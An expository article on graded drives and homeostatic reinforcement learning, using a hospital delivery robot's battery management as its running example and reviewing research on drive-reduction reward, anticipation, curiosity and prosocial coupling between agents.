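# Graded Motivational States and Drives in Artificial Agents

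## What motivational states are and how agents are given them

An artificial agent's motivational state is the set of pushes and pulls acting on its behaviour at a given moment. Engineers build such states into agents that have to maintain something internal, usually their energy supply, while doing a job. For example, a hospital robot cannot deliver parcels while charging, but if its battery dies in a corridor, it delivers nothing until someone fetches it. Its control program therefore has to determine when it stops working and goes to charge.

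One controller for this robot uses threshold-based control, in which behaviour changes only when a variable crosses a fixed value. It sends the robot to charge only when the battery is below 20%, so the robot delivers at 21% exactly as it does at 95%. Another controller uses graded control. It computes a tendency to charge that rises steadily as the battery falls, and weighs it against the tendency to keep delivering.

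Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, called a fixed recharge threshold a standard approach in both the research literature and commercial robots, and products still work this way. According to Roborock's support page *What is the lowest percentage of battery*, the company's robotic mowers return to the charger at 15% and restart at 85%. The second threshold is necessary because a robot with only the first would leave the charger just above 15% and return almost immediately. Open-RMF, a free program for coordinating fleets of robots, has settings for both thresholds. A delivery fleet's configuration in *Dynamic Charging*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, sets the recharge threshold at 20% and has the robots charge to 100%. According to another thread there, *How does the automatic go to battery task work?*, the software also estimates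 how far a task would drain the battery. If the forecast falls below the threshold, it checks whether charging first would make the task possible, and if not, it discards that order of tasks.

For a graded design, there is a recent example from research on navigation. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulated agents that search a gridded area for a hidden target, and gave each agent a motivational signal M:

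M = ξ₁(1 − b) + ξ₂τ

Here b is the fraction of battery charge remaining, τ is the fraction of the available mission time that has elapsed, and the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂, which the researchers chose empirically, set how much each term counts. Each percentage point of lost charge raises M by the same amount, whatever the battery level.

The delivery robot's battery charge is an internal variable. The set point is the value at which the robot should keep that variable, say a full battery. The need is the measured gap between the two, so at 30% charge the robot has a need of 70 points. The drive is how strongly that need pushes the robot towards acts that would meet it. Two robots with the same need can have quite different drives, depending on the drive function, which is the formula that converts need into drive. As the robot charges, its need shrinks and its drive weakens, which is called satiation.

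An agent can be motivated by incentives in its surroundings as well as by internal needs. Automated Warehouse's *Power Management for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes opportunity charging, in which a robot with a few minutes between deliveries tops up at a free charger, provided its type of battery tolerates this. The robot may be at 70% and have no urgent need to charge, but a free charger nearby gives it an incentive to do so. A simple 20% rule cannot produce this behaviour, because it ignores chargers until the battery is low. Needs and incentives can also work together. Wawerla and Vaughan discuss a rule by Spier and McFarland that selects actions based on the size of a deficit and the presence of a cue, and that can handle a problem with two resources. They object that the rule is purely reactive and so ignores what is lost by switching between activities.

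### Three places where control can be graded

"Graded" can describe the internal variable, the mapping from need to tendency, or the final choice of action. A controller can be graded at one of these stages and abrupt at another.

The internal variable comes from a sensor. Wawerla and Vaughan modelled a robot with a 2.8 ampere-hour battery and a gauge that could distinguish just under 3,000 charge levels, so the variable was technically discrete but changed in very small steps. If a robot's only battery sensor is a low-charge warning light, the variable has two values, and later calculations cannot recover the detail that the sensor didn't measure.

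The two delivery controllers differ in their mapping. Both may read the same fine-grained gauge, but the 20% controller reduces the reading to a yes or a no, while the graded controller turns it into a tendency that can take any value between 0 and 1.

That leaves the choice of act, and here the robot faces a plain physical fact: it cannot half go to the charger. Suppose that its tendency to charge equals the missing fraction of the battery, and that its tendency to deliver stays at 0.6. If the stronger tendency simply wins, a rule known as winner-take-all, the robot delivers at 41% and charges at 39%. An onlooker would take it for a threshold robot with its line at 40%. Shan and colleagues use a softer rule, the softmax, which picks acts at random but gives better odds to those with higher scores. For the delivery robot, with c as the tendency to charge and d as the tendency to deliver,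 the chance of charging is

e^(c/T) / (e^(c/T) + e^(d/T))

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. The table works this out for a temperature of 0.1.

| Battery | Rule "charge below 20%" | Graded tendency to charge | Act if the stronger tendency wins | Chance of charging under softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | deliver | 0.10 | deliver | under 1% |
| 50% | deliver | 0.50 | deliver | 27% |
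| 41% | deliver | 0.59 | deliver | 48% |
| 39% | deliver | 0.61 | charge | 52% |
| 21% | deliver | 0.79 | charge | 87% |
| 19% | charge | 0.81 | charge | 89% |

The winner-take-all robot is graded in its variable and its mapping and abrupt in its acts. It might seem that the grading has then achieved nothing, but the switching point now depends on everything else that bears on the robot. An urgent parcel that raises the tendency to deliver to 0.85 moves the switch down to 15% charge. An empty parcel queue that lowers it to 0.2 moves the switch up to 80%. The 20% line stays where it is until someone edits the configuration file. (An error in the battery gauge also affects the two controllers differently, which matters for predicting them.)

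### Where the idea came from

Robot designers still start from the drive-reduction theory that the psychologist Clark Hull put forward in 1943. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* (2018) bases a robot's drives on it. In Hull's theory, deprivation puts an animal into an aversive state, the drive, which raises its general level of excitation. A behaviour such as drinking removes the deprivation and so reduces the drive. That reduction reinforces the behaviour, making the animal more likely to repeat it when the same need returns.

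*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* gives Hull's formula for the tendency to respond as habit strength multiplied by drive. Because the two are multiplied, an animal does not respond if either is zero, however strong the other is. Hull's drive is a general one, fed from several sources, which energises whatever the animal has learned to do. Robot designers usually tie each drive to one need, so that a low battery pushes the robot towards the charger.

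Drive theorists mostly took drives to be unpleasant, and robotics papers have inherited their wording. In the delivery robot, a drive is a control variable, a number such as 0.7 computed from a battery reading, and calling it a drive does not imply that the robot feels anything. Even in animals, a drive may motivate behaviour without being unpleasant. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that mice eat when researchers stimulate certain neurons in the hypothalamus, and that in one study the mice later avoided a flavour that had accompanied the stimulation, as if the hunger had been unpleasant. In other experiments, mice worked to switch on the same kind of neurons.

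Hull's theory had difficulty explaining exploration. *On what motivates us* (Morris, Grehl and colleagues, 2022) describes how hungry rats endured painful electric shocks to explore a new place, and how rhesus monkeys worked at puzzles with no biological reason or outside reward for doing so. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White reviewed such evidence and argued that drives for food, water, sex and escape do not account for exploratory behaviour. This refutes the claim that every act serves a bodily deficit, but deficits may still influence behaviour, and do so more strongly as they grow. The delivery robot example depends only on this weaker claim.

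Some theorists tried to save the larger claim by proposing that animals have optimal levels of mental as well as bodily states, and return to them as they return to a normal temperature. Computer scientists have mostly made exploration rewarding in itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) put a simulated agent in a playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey, and rewarded it for surprising events. A follow-up, *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005), explains that the reward for each event was proportional to the agent's error in predicting it. As the predictions improved, the reward faded and the agent turned to something else. This looks rather like satiation, though no set point is involved.

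It is also unclear whether reducing a drive is much of a reward. Berridge describes dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein but kept eating their usual meals until they were obese. Rats that could press a bar to send food straight to their stomachs earned at most about 30% of their normal intake. He concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive and does little by itself. A designer can still stipulate that reducing a robot's drive counts as a reward, whatever is true of animals. But *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), which takes its definitions of need and drive from Hull, is meant to explain living animals as well as provide a method for machines. Berridge's evidence counts against it as an explanation of animals.

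Robot builders also had ways to switch a robot between activities without using drives. A finite-state controller is a list of modes and the conditions for passing from one to another. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot has four modes: refuelling, travelling to the work site, working, and travelling back. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed an alternative that grew into behaviour-based control. Brooks stacked layers of simple modules that all run at once. A higher layer can take over by suppressing the outputs of a lower one, which keeps running. A robot built this way wandered around a laboratory. Suppression is all-or-nothing, and the scheme has no general measure of how badly the robot needs what a given layer provides. A drive adds that measure. A robot with several drives also needs arbitration, a step that decides which drive directs its next act.

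### Learning from reward

In the controllers described so far, a programmer wrote the rule that leads from battery level to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds the rule by trial and error. The state is the agent's situation as the learning program represents it. For the delivery robot, this might be its position, its battery level and the parcels waiting. An action is something the agent can do next, such as driving to the lift or docking at a charger. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that is higher for better outcomes and may be negative. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward over time.

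Reward over time is usually defined with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, since a reward tomorrow may be worth less than one now. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give the standard definition, in which the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one time step. Distant rewards count almost in full when γ is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0.

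Wawerla and Vaughan's simulated robot earned one unit of reward for every second at work, and each second of delay multiplied a unit's worth by 0.9997. At that rate, a unit earned an hour from now is worth about a third of a unit earned at once. They show that, because work done now is worth more than the same work done later, the robot should keep working until it has just enough energy left to reach the charger. With a trip of about 85 seconds and their figures for the motor and battery, that is less than 2% of a full charge, far below 20%. If work loses value fast enough, as in a rescue, the robot earns most by never recharging and spending all its energy on the task. Their model assumes constant, known rates of consumption and a charger that always works. Much of the gap between 2% and 20% is presumably the extra reserve a robot needs when these assumptions don't hold.

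In textbook diagrams, an agent's reward comes from the environment, through a component called the critic. Barto and colleagues point out that an animal's critic is in its head, and they divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that holds the motivational system. A robot's battery gauge belongs to the internal part, as does any formula that uses the gauge to compute reward. They add that designers ordinarily write a new reward for every problem, such as 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss, which amounts to building a special-purpose motivational system by hand each time.

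A designer can therefore put a drive in either the rule for choosing acts or the reward. A drive in the rule directly fixes how a given battery level affects the robot's choices, whereas a drive in the reward fixes only how bad a low battery is, and the robot has to learn what to do about it, such as setting off early when the charger is far away. Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts the drive in the reward, which it defines as the reduction of a drive. Shan and colleagues also use the reward, but they subtract a multiple of M at every step, so the penalty for each move grows as the battery drains. This is meant to discourage wasteful routes. Their table of learned values has an entry for each position and action but does not distinguish between battery levels. A delivery robot with a table like that could not learn one action for a full battery and another for an empty one at the same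 spot in the corridor, because that requires the battery level to be part of the state.

A robot with no drive may still learn to recharge. If it is rewarded only for delivering parcels, recharging leads to more reward because the robot cannot deliver with a dead battery. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot, which earns reward only for work, goes to its charger for this reason. If the reward also includes a drive, a low battery reduces the robot's reward even when no parcels are waiting.

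## How a need becomes a graded drive and a reward

A robot that earns reward by reducing a drive needs a formula for the drive. Most work on homeostatic reinforcement learning uses the one that Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They treat the agent's internal variables as coordinates, so that its condition at any moment is a point in a space, and its set points together mark the ideal point. The drive measures how far apart the two points are. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the sizes of the agent's needs, the drive D is

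D = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The formula raises each need to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. Both exponents are free for the designer to choose. The reward for a step is then the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The reward is positive when the agent moves towards its set points and negative when it moves away. Going past a set point also counts as moving away, so an agent that eats when it is already full gets a negative reward.

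### What the exponents do

When n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the needs. With a single need, this is just the need squared. An agent that is short of three units of food has a drive of 9. Eating one unit reduces the need to 2 and the drive to 4, so the agent gets a reward of 5. An agent that is short of only one unit gets a reward of 1 for eating the same amount.

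Suppose the hungrier agent also lacks three units of water. Its drive starts at √(81 + 81), about 12.7, and one unit of food lowers it to √(16 + 81), about 9.8. The reward for the food is now only about 2.9, although the agent is as hungry as before.

Suppose the agent whose only deficit is three units of food can choose between one unit for certain and an even chance of zero or two units. Two units would cut its drive from 9 to 1 and give a reward of 8, so the gamble's average reward is 4, compared with 5 for the certain unit.

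The example shows four properties that Keramati and Gutkin wanted the drive function to have. A larger amount is more rewarding, up to the set point. The same amount is more rewarding when the agent needs it more, and less rewarding when other needs are unmet. The agent also avoids risk. They show that all four properties hold below the set points if n > m > 1. They chose this range to fit animal behaviour, so the fit does little to confirm the theory. For instance, rats work harder for food when they are more deprived of it, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

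The table repeats the example with two other choices of exponents. With n = m = 2, the drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and with n = m = 1 it is the sum of the needs.

| What the agent receives | n = 4, m = 2 | Euclidean distance | Sum of needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at a need of 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit at a need of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit at a need of 3, with a second need at 3 | 2.9 | 0.64 | 1 |
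| One unit at a need of 1, with a second need at 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Even chance of zero or two units at a need of 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With Euclidean distance and one need, a unit of charge always gives a reward of 1, and the agent is indifferent to risk. Its drive grows with the need, but a unit is no more rewarding when the battery is nearly empty than when it is nearly full. Growing urgency therefore comes from the exponents, not from the set point alone. A second unmet need restores some urgency even with Euclidean distance. If that need is 3, a unit gives a reward of 0.64 when the first need is 3 and 0.16 when it is 1. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) used this distance and derived from it both the effect of deprivation and the dampening effect of other needs.

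The exponents differ between papers, so they are worth checking before implementing the formula. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), an earlier version of the theory, gives the condition as m > n > 2, which has m and n the wrong way round. With n = 2 and m = 4, the reward for a unit of food would be 1 at a need of 1 and 0.32 at a need of 3, so food would become less rewarding as the agent got hungrier. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues uses m for the power. The 2014 paper has the exponents right, but its inequality for the dampening effect has the wrong sign.

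### Why maximising the reward keeps needs small

The agent in these examples looks one step ahead, whereas a reinforcement learning agent maximises its reward over time. Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is that maximising discounted drive reduction also minimises discounted deviation from the set points.

Call the drive at the start D₀, and the drive after each step D₁, D₂ and so on. Without discounting, the total reward over T steps is

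(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each drive value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). An agent that doesn't discount therefore has no reason to prefer one route over another if both start and end in the same place.

For example, suppose the drive is the need squared and two robots each start with a need of 3. The first charges straight away, and its need over the next four steps is 2, 1, 0, 0. The second keeps working until its battery is nearly flat and then swaps it, so its need is 4, 5, 6, 0. Both earn a total reward of 9, because in both cases the drive falls from 9 to 0 overall.

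With a discount factor γ below 1, the drives no longer cancel. D₁ appears once with a minus and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The later drives leave similar remainders, and the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀. The bracket is the discounted sum of all its future drives, so it can raise the total reward only by making that sum smaller, which proves the theorem. With γ at 0.9, the robot that charges straight away earns about 8.5 and the one that waits earns about 2.2.

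Keramati and Gutkin compare the agent to someone on a hill walk between two fixed points, where height stands for drive. Without discounting, the agent's total reward is the net descent, which depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly say this of the summed height, which also depends on the route. A walker who spends an hour on a ridge has a greater summed height than one who spends it in the valley, even though their net descent is the same.

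Their proof covers only routes that end at the set point. If a route ends elsewhere, the final drive adds a term to the total. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) includes this term for episodes of any length. The total still cannot exceed D₀, even if the agent tampers with its needs, which matters for safety. Laurencon and colleagues proved the theorem in continuous time for agents that may never reach the set point, provided their needs stay within bounds.

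They also objected that in the original model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing. Their simulated agent has a body that drifts away from its set points on its own, and the theorem still holds. The body also reintroduces some thresholds. Above one level of muscle fatigue the agent cannot run, and above a higher level it cannot walk.

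#### How much a delay costs

When γ is close to 1, the factor (1 − γ) is small, so an agent loses little reward by waiting one step to meet a need that stays the same. Suppose a robot has a need of 6 and could meet it all at once for a reward of 36. If it waits one step and the need stays at 6, it gets 36γ instead. With γ at 0.99, it loses only 0.36 by waiting.

If drive reduction is the robot's only reward, this small penalty is enough, because no other reward competes with it. But if the robot also earns 0.5 for every step spent delivering parcels, it earns more by continuing to deliver at a need of 6, as long as the need does not grow. A designer could instead subtract the whole drive from the robot's reward at every step, which would make the penalty for the same delay 36. The two schemes rank all policies identically for an agent with no other reward, but when other rewards are added,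 the drive counts a hundred times as much under the second scheme. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* multiplies the drive reduction by a scaling factor, and a designer can use such a factor to make up the difference.

#### The missing discount factor

Drive reduction closely resembles reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes a method by Ng, Harada and Russell for doing this without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, this changes the return of every policy by the same constant.

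If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is

D(before) − γD(after)

Keramati and Gutkin's reward lacks the γ, and their theorem depends on its absence. With the γ included, the drives would cancel even under discounting, and an agent with no other reward would be indifferent between a full battery and a permanently low one. Leaving it out adds a penalty of (1 − γ) times the drive at every step, and the agent ranks the routes by this penalty.

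The rewards cancel only over a whole return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still carry positive rewards. A robot that drains and recharges its battery goes around such a loop and gets a positive reward each time it charges.

### Acting before the need arises

Animals often act before they have a need. They eat before their energy falls, and shiver at a signal that cold is coming. Hull's theory does not easily explain this, because an animal at its set point has no drive to reduce. An agent that maximises drive reduction over time can learn to act before a need arises.

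Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which a bell rings before a simulated animal gets cold. At each stage, the animal can shiver or not. At first, the bell does not affect its behavior, the cold lowers its temperature below the set point, and it loses reward. If it happens to shiver at the bell, it loses a little reward at once, because its temperature rises above the set point, but it loses less when the cold comes. The learning algorithm attributes this smaller loss to the choice made at the bell. After training, the animal shivers when the bell rings but not before.

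In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin worked out how much an animal should shiver before the cold arrives. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by two degrees, and its drive is the square of the deviation from its ideal temperature. If the animal does nothing, its drive is 0 before the cold and 4 after. If it first warms itself by one degree, it is one degree too warm before the cold and one degree too cold after, so its drive is 1 both times. When the discount factor γ is just below 1, the best amount of shivering is enough to offset half the coming drop. When γ is exactly 1, every amount earns a total reward of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

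The exponents matter here too, because the case for preparing in this example rests on the assumption that one large deviation is worse than two small ones. With plain distance, the deviations add up to two degrees whether the animal shivers or not, and discounting makes later deviations count for less, so the animal does best not to shiver. If the cold lasts longer than the early warmth, however, shivering can be worthwhile even with plain distance.

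A hospital robot could learn something similar. If its charger is out of service from noon until two every day, a robot that waits until its battery falls to 20% may reach that level at 12:30 and be unable to charge until two. A robot that learns from drive reduction can learn to charge at 11:40, even with its battery at 70%, provided that the state it learns from includes the time as well as the battery level.

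Anticipation can also cause errors. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent made the same error because it had learned to respond to the signal. A robot that has learned a charger's timetable would keep charging early for a while after the timetable changed.

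#### Reward before relief

Food takes time to digest, but animals find it rewarding as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the agent compute its reward from an estimate of how much the food will reduce its drive, based on taste and other sensations. This lets them answer part of Berridge's evidence against drive reduction. Food that goes straight into the stomach or a vein has no taste, so its estimated benefit is zero and the animal doesn't learn to work for it. They reproduced an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same water delivered to the stomach.

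Keramati and Gutkin's drive function alone doesn't explain why Berridge's fully fed dogs kept eating, because it makes food punishing to an agent at its set point. To account for overeating, they add a fixed bonus for tasty food, which the agent receives regardless of need. They show that when the drive is the need squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point. The bonus looks more like an incentive than a need, and the drive function doesn't predict its size.

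The theorem also depends on the estimates being right on average. A robot rewarded for docking, before its battery gauge had moved, would still be rewarded at a charger with a broken contact.

#### Learning without going too far

An agent usually has to visit a bad state to learn that it is bad, which is dangerous if the state is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, knew nothing, and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the greatest deviation was 61 units. An agent that moves at random soon turns back, and by then it has learned that outward steps reduce its reward, so it is less likely to take them again.

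This case is favourable because the agent can undo any step and its internal state changes only when it acts. A robot's battery, by contrast, drains while the robot explores, and an untrained robot may well run out of power before it first finds the charger. The agents also stayed within bounds when Keramati and Gutkin turned discounting off, so the theorem does not explain the result.

### Who chooses the set points and exponents

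In machine learning, people write the reward by hand, but no one does this for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* They think an animal must work out its own rewards, and that drive reduction explains how. For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin attribute the set points and exponents to evolution. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* likewise presents them as fundamental to an agent's viability, and so not arbitrary.

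A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to decide which variables count as needs, where their set points lie and how steeply the drive rises. The designer no longer writes the reward directly, but these choices determine it. Viability gives some guidance, since a low battery charge is bad whatever the robot is for, but it does not determine whether the set point should be 80% or 100%.

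Survival data may help a designer choose the drive function's exponents, n and m. Yoshida and colleagues mention an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the function's properties are compatible with curves of survival probability. A designer could record how often robots run flat from each battery level and give the drive a similar shape. For a delivery robot, the risk probably stays close to zero until the charge is barely enough for the trip to the charger, then climbs steeply. A high ratio of n to m approximates this shape, and raising the ratio can bring the graded drive as close to a threshold as the designer likes. If the only need is charge, measured as the missing fraction of a full battery, the drive at half charge is a quarter of its maximum when n/m is 2 and about a thousandth of it when n/m is 10.

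The exponents also affect how the agent divides its effort between needs. In the example with n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that lacks three units each of food and water gets a reward of about 3.7 for two units of food, and about 7.1 for one unit of each. Juechems and Summerfield point out that as both exponents increase, the drive depends more and more on the largest need.

Units also matter, because the formula adds different kinds of quantities. Suppose a robot is 30 percentage points below its battery set point and 3 degrees above its temperature set point. Raised to the fourth power, these become 810,000 and 81, so the robot almost ignores its temperature. If the designer measures charge in tenths of a battery instead, both needs are 3 and count equally. Some designers add explicit weights. Laurencon and colleagues leave them out, partly to make the theory easier to analyse, and let the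 agent learn which resources are hard to get.

#### When avoiding risk is a mistake

Keramati and Gutkin argue that avoiding risk makes sense because a large deviation may be fatal. But avoiding risk can also be fatal. Juechems and Summerfield describe birds that make risky foraging choices at dusk because they need a minimum amount of energy to survive a cold night. A bird that needs two more units will die if it chooses a guaranteed one unit, but it has an even chance of living if it chooses an even chance of two.

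Juechems and Summerfield think that the theory accommodates this, with the energy needed for the night as the set point. But the set point is not enough, because with n greater than m the immediate reward still favours the certain unit, by 3 to 2 for a bird that lacks two units. Survival here depends on a threshold in the world, which a smooth drive function does not contain, so the agent would have to learn what happens during the night to a bird that starts it one unit short.

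#### Set points for other goals

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set points for goals that have nothing to do with the body, such as financial stability or professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer then acts to reduce the distance to that goal, first by studying for exams and later by applying to law school. They concede that a set point for wealth seems odd, since rich people often want to be richer. But their evidence for one includes taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful.

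With this idea, a designer could write almost any task as a need, but it doesn't yet explain how an agent acquires a new set point. Juechems and Summerfield say a full theory would have to specify how agents learn which states bring them closer to a goal.

### Curiosity

Curiosity is harder to model this way because it is unclear how much novelty an agent should have. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards with an underlying regulatory system, and name novelty and social rewards as a key challenge for future work.

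Yoshida and colleagues propose giving the agent one reward for reducing its drives and a separate one for exploring. This is simple, but the theorem no longer applies to the total reward, because the policy that maximizes it may leave needs unmet. For example, if the need holds steady at 6 and γ is 0.99, any exploration bonus above 0.36 per step outweighs the reward lost by delaying a recharge, so the robot stays away from its charger. A bonus for surprise fades with familiarity, but it may not fade soon enough in a building that keeps changing.

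Another option is to give curiosity a set point anyway. Metoyer built agents with a need to explore that grows a little at every step and drops by 0.1 whenever the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. The set point is zero, and the drive is the sum of the squared needs. Ignoring the growth, a new view gives a reward of 0.09 when the need is at 0.5 and 0.01 when it is at 0.1. An agent that has just seen many new things therefore has little reason to look for more until the need grows back, at a rate the designer chooses.

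In Metoyer's experiments, the agents' curiosity was graded and satiable, like hunger. They had to find a key and open a door, which also earned them rewards for meeting other needs. Once Metoyer controlled for these extra rewards, making curiosity satiable didn't help the agents explore. This is one set of experiments in small simulated mazes, so it doesn't rule the approach out.

An agent may also explore without any curiosity reward, because what it finds can serve its other needs. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an agent that has found water and must keep returning to it while it searches for food. In principle, drive reduction already rewards this search, since food will reduce the agent's hunger, but the reward comes only after the agent finds the food. Until then, it has nothing to learn from.

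## Training one agent on several drives

An agent with several needs has to learn where it can meet each one and which to meet first. Researchers have trained agents to do this by drive reduction, mostly in simulation. They generally use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates how good a situation or an action is. Storing these estimates in a table would be unwieldy, because four needs with ten levels each make 10,000 internal states, and the table would have to cover all of them for every place the agent can be.

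Laurencon and colleagues simulated an agent that had to find four resources and limit two kinds of fatigue. The resources lay at fixed points in a closed two-dimensional world and never ran out. The agent saw only part of the world at a time, and could walk, run, turn, sleep or consume a resource within reach. It could compute its drive from the start, but it had to learn how its body and surroundings responded to its actions. One neural network learned to predict those responses, and another learned to estimate the discounted sum of future drive. The agent usually chose the action for which the two networks together predicted the least drive, and sometimes acted at random to explore.

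After training, the researchers mapped the long-run estimate for an agent that lacked a single resource. Predicted drive was lower near the missing resource, whichever of the four it was, so the network had learned that a location's value depends on what the agent needs. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. They report only these maps and their observations of the agent's behaviour, and they did not compare the agent with another learner. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, used the same approach in a world with two resources and again report that the agent learned to regulate itself.

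Two experiments from 2024 used bodies that are harder to control. In the first, as Yoshida and colleagues describe it, a simulated agent received camera images and other sensory input, and controlled its body through continuous values instead of a short list of moves. It had to move to reach food, so it learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating its internal state. The second applied drive reduction to a physical robot, which the review cites as evidence that the method works outside simulation. The review gives no figures for either experiment. It supports the claim that drive reduction can train such bodies, but doesn't show whether a hand-written reward would train them faster or better.

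Needs can also affect one another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever during an infection, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover. The deviations are larger at first but smaller over the whole illness. An agent that maximises long-run drive reduction can learn to accept the larger early deviations, and anyone who monitored only its temperature would wrongly conclude that its control had failed.

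### Coupling an agent's needs to a partner's

An agent's drive can also include someone else's needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* tests whether this leads to behaviour that benefits others. Its simplest environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the owner, has all the food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The owner can eat, which keeps its energy high, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

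Yoshida and Man varied two things: whether the owner could observe its partner's energy, and whether its drive was coupled to its partner's. A coupled owner has the drive

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Each of the four combinations was trained 20 times with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Without coupling, the owner rarely passed any food and the runs stayed short, even when it could see that its partner was low. With coupling, the owner learned to share and both agents survived much longer.

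Coupling an agent's drive to its partner's gives it a reason to share food. An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when its energy is high, a difference of roughly 2.94. An owner with high energy that passes its food instead of eating it takes a 10% risk of going low, which adds 0.29 to its expected drive. If the owner is coupled to a partner with low energy, passing the food also lowers the owner's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, which far outweighs the risk. An uncoupled owner takes the same risk without this reduction.

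Yoshida and Man point out, before they report any training, that eating is always the best action for an owner whose drive depends only on its own energy, and that information about the partner cannot change this. The reward alone therefore explains why an owner that observes its partner, but whose drive is not coupled to the partner's state, fails to share. The training adds evidence that a standard learner finds the sharing policy once the reward favours it.

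Observation helps a coupled owner share efficiently. Feeding a partner that already has high energy prevents only a 10% chance of a drop, so the owner gains about 0.15 and loses 0.29. An owner that can observe its partner should therefore wait until the partner's energy is low. In the experiment, coupled owners that could observe their partner passed food more often when its energy was low, while those that could not kept their partner oversupplied.

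#### Reading the partner's state

In a second environment, the owner must carry each piece of food from one end of a row of five positions to its partner at the other end. Energy is now a continuous variable. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food, and the run ends when either agent's energy is more than 1 away from its set point. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps.

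In one version of this experiment, the owner saw its partner's energy only through an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from that energy. An identical network computed the owner's own expressions, so the owner could learn to decode them by comparing them with its own energy, and then apply the decoder to its partner. This works only if both agents express the same state in the same way.

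Runs lasted about 350 steps when owners could observe but were not coupled, close to the lifespan of a partner that nobody feeds. Coupling alone extended the average to 2,147 steps (±558). With both coupling and observation, the average was 2,625 steps (±499) when the owner observed the raw expression and 2,812 (±368) when it observed the decoded energy. These margins of error are wide, so the grid results do not establish that observation added anything. Coupled owners with an untrained decoder still averaged 1,628 steps, which surprised Yoshida and Man. A random decoder's output presumably still varies with the partner's energy, and may sometimes reward feeding it.

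#### When a partner is useful

In a third environment, even an uncoupled agent has a reason to keep its partner alive, because it may later need the partner's help. Both agents roam a two-dimensional field, and either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, but uncoupled agents did not.

The discount factor probably explains much of this. An accident strikes a given agent about once in 2,000 steps, and with Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The future benefit of having a partner to call on therefore has almost no weight. A learner with a longer horizon might discover mutual rescue without coupling, so this result is weaker evidence for the necessity of coupling than the food-sharing result, where an uncoupled owner could never gain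 by sharing.

### One learner or one for each need

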